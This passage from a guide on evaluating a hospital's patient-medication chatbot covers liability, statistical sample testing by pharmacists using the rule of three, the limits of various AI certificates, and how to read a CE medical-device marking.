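| What happens after an update? | The vendor has a procedure for changes | A contract that requires notice, and a repeat of the sample test |
| Is its use legal? | Nothing | Whether the rules for medical devices apply |
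| Who pays for a mistake? | Nothing | The contract and the insurance |

The last question matters more than buyers may expect. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report to the UK Parliament, found that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which here would be the hospital.

For the sample test, pharmacists could mark the chatbot's answers to 300 real patient questions. If they found no dangerous mistakes, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1 percent on the rate of dangerous answers, which could still mean five a day if the chatbot answers 500 questions daily. Marking 3,000 answers at two minutes each would take 100 hours and could lower the bound to one dangerous answer every two days. If that is still too many, the hospital could limit the chatbot to simpler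 questions, or have a pharmacist approve any answer that mentions a dose.

Other certificates would help fill in different rows of the table. A UAE mark would be some evidence about leaks, although the laboratory wouldn't have tested the chatbot with this hospital's records. A Maltese certificate would show that the system matched its description at the time of the audit. An AI Verify report could help assess the accuracy of the answers, but only if the vendor's test questions resembled those that patients ask.

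The most useful document would probably be a CE marking for a medical device whose stated purpose is advising patients on their medicines. The hospital should read that purpose carefully, since approval for sending reminders wouldn't cover advice on doses. It should also look for a four-digit number next to the marking, which identifies the notified body that assessed the device. If the number is missing, the manufacturer probably did its own assessment.
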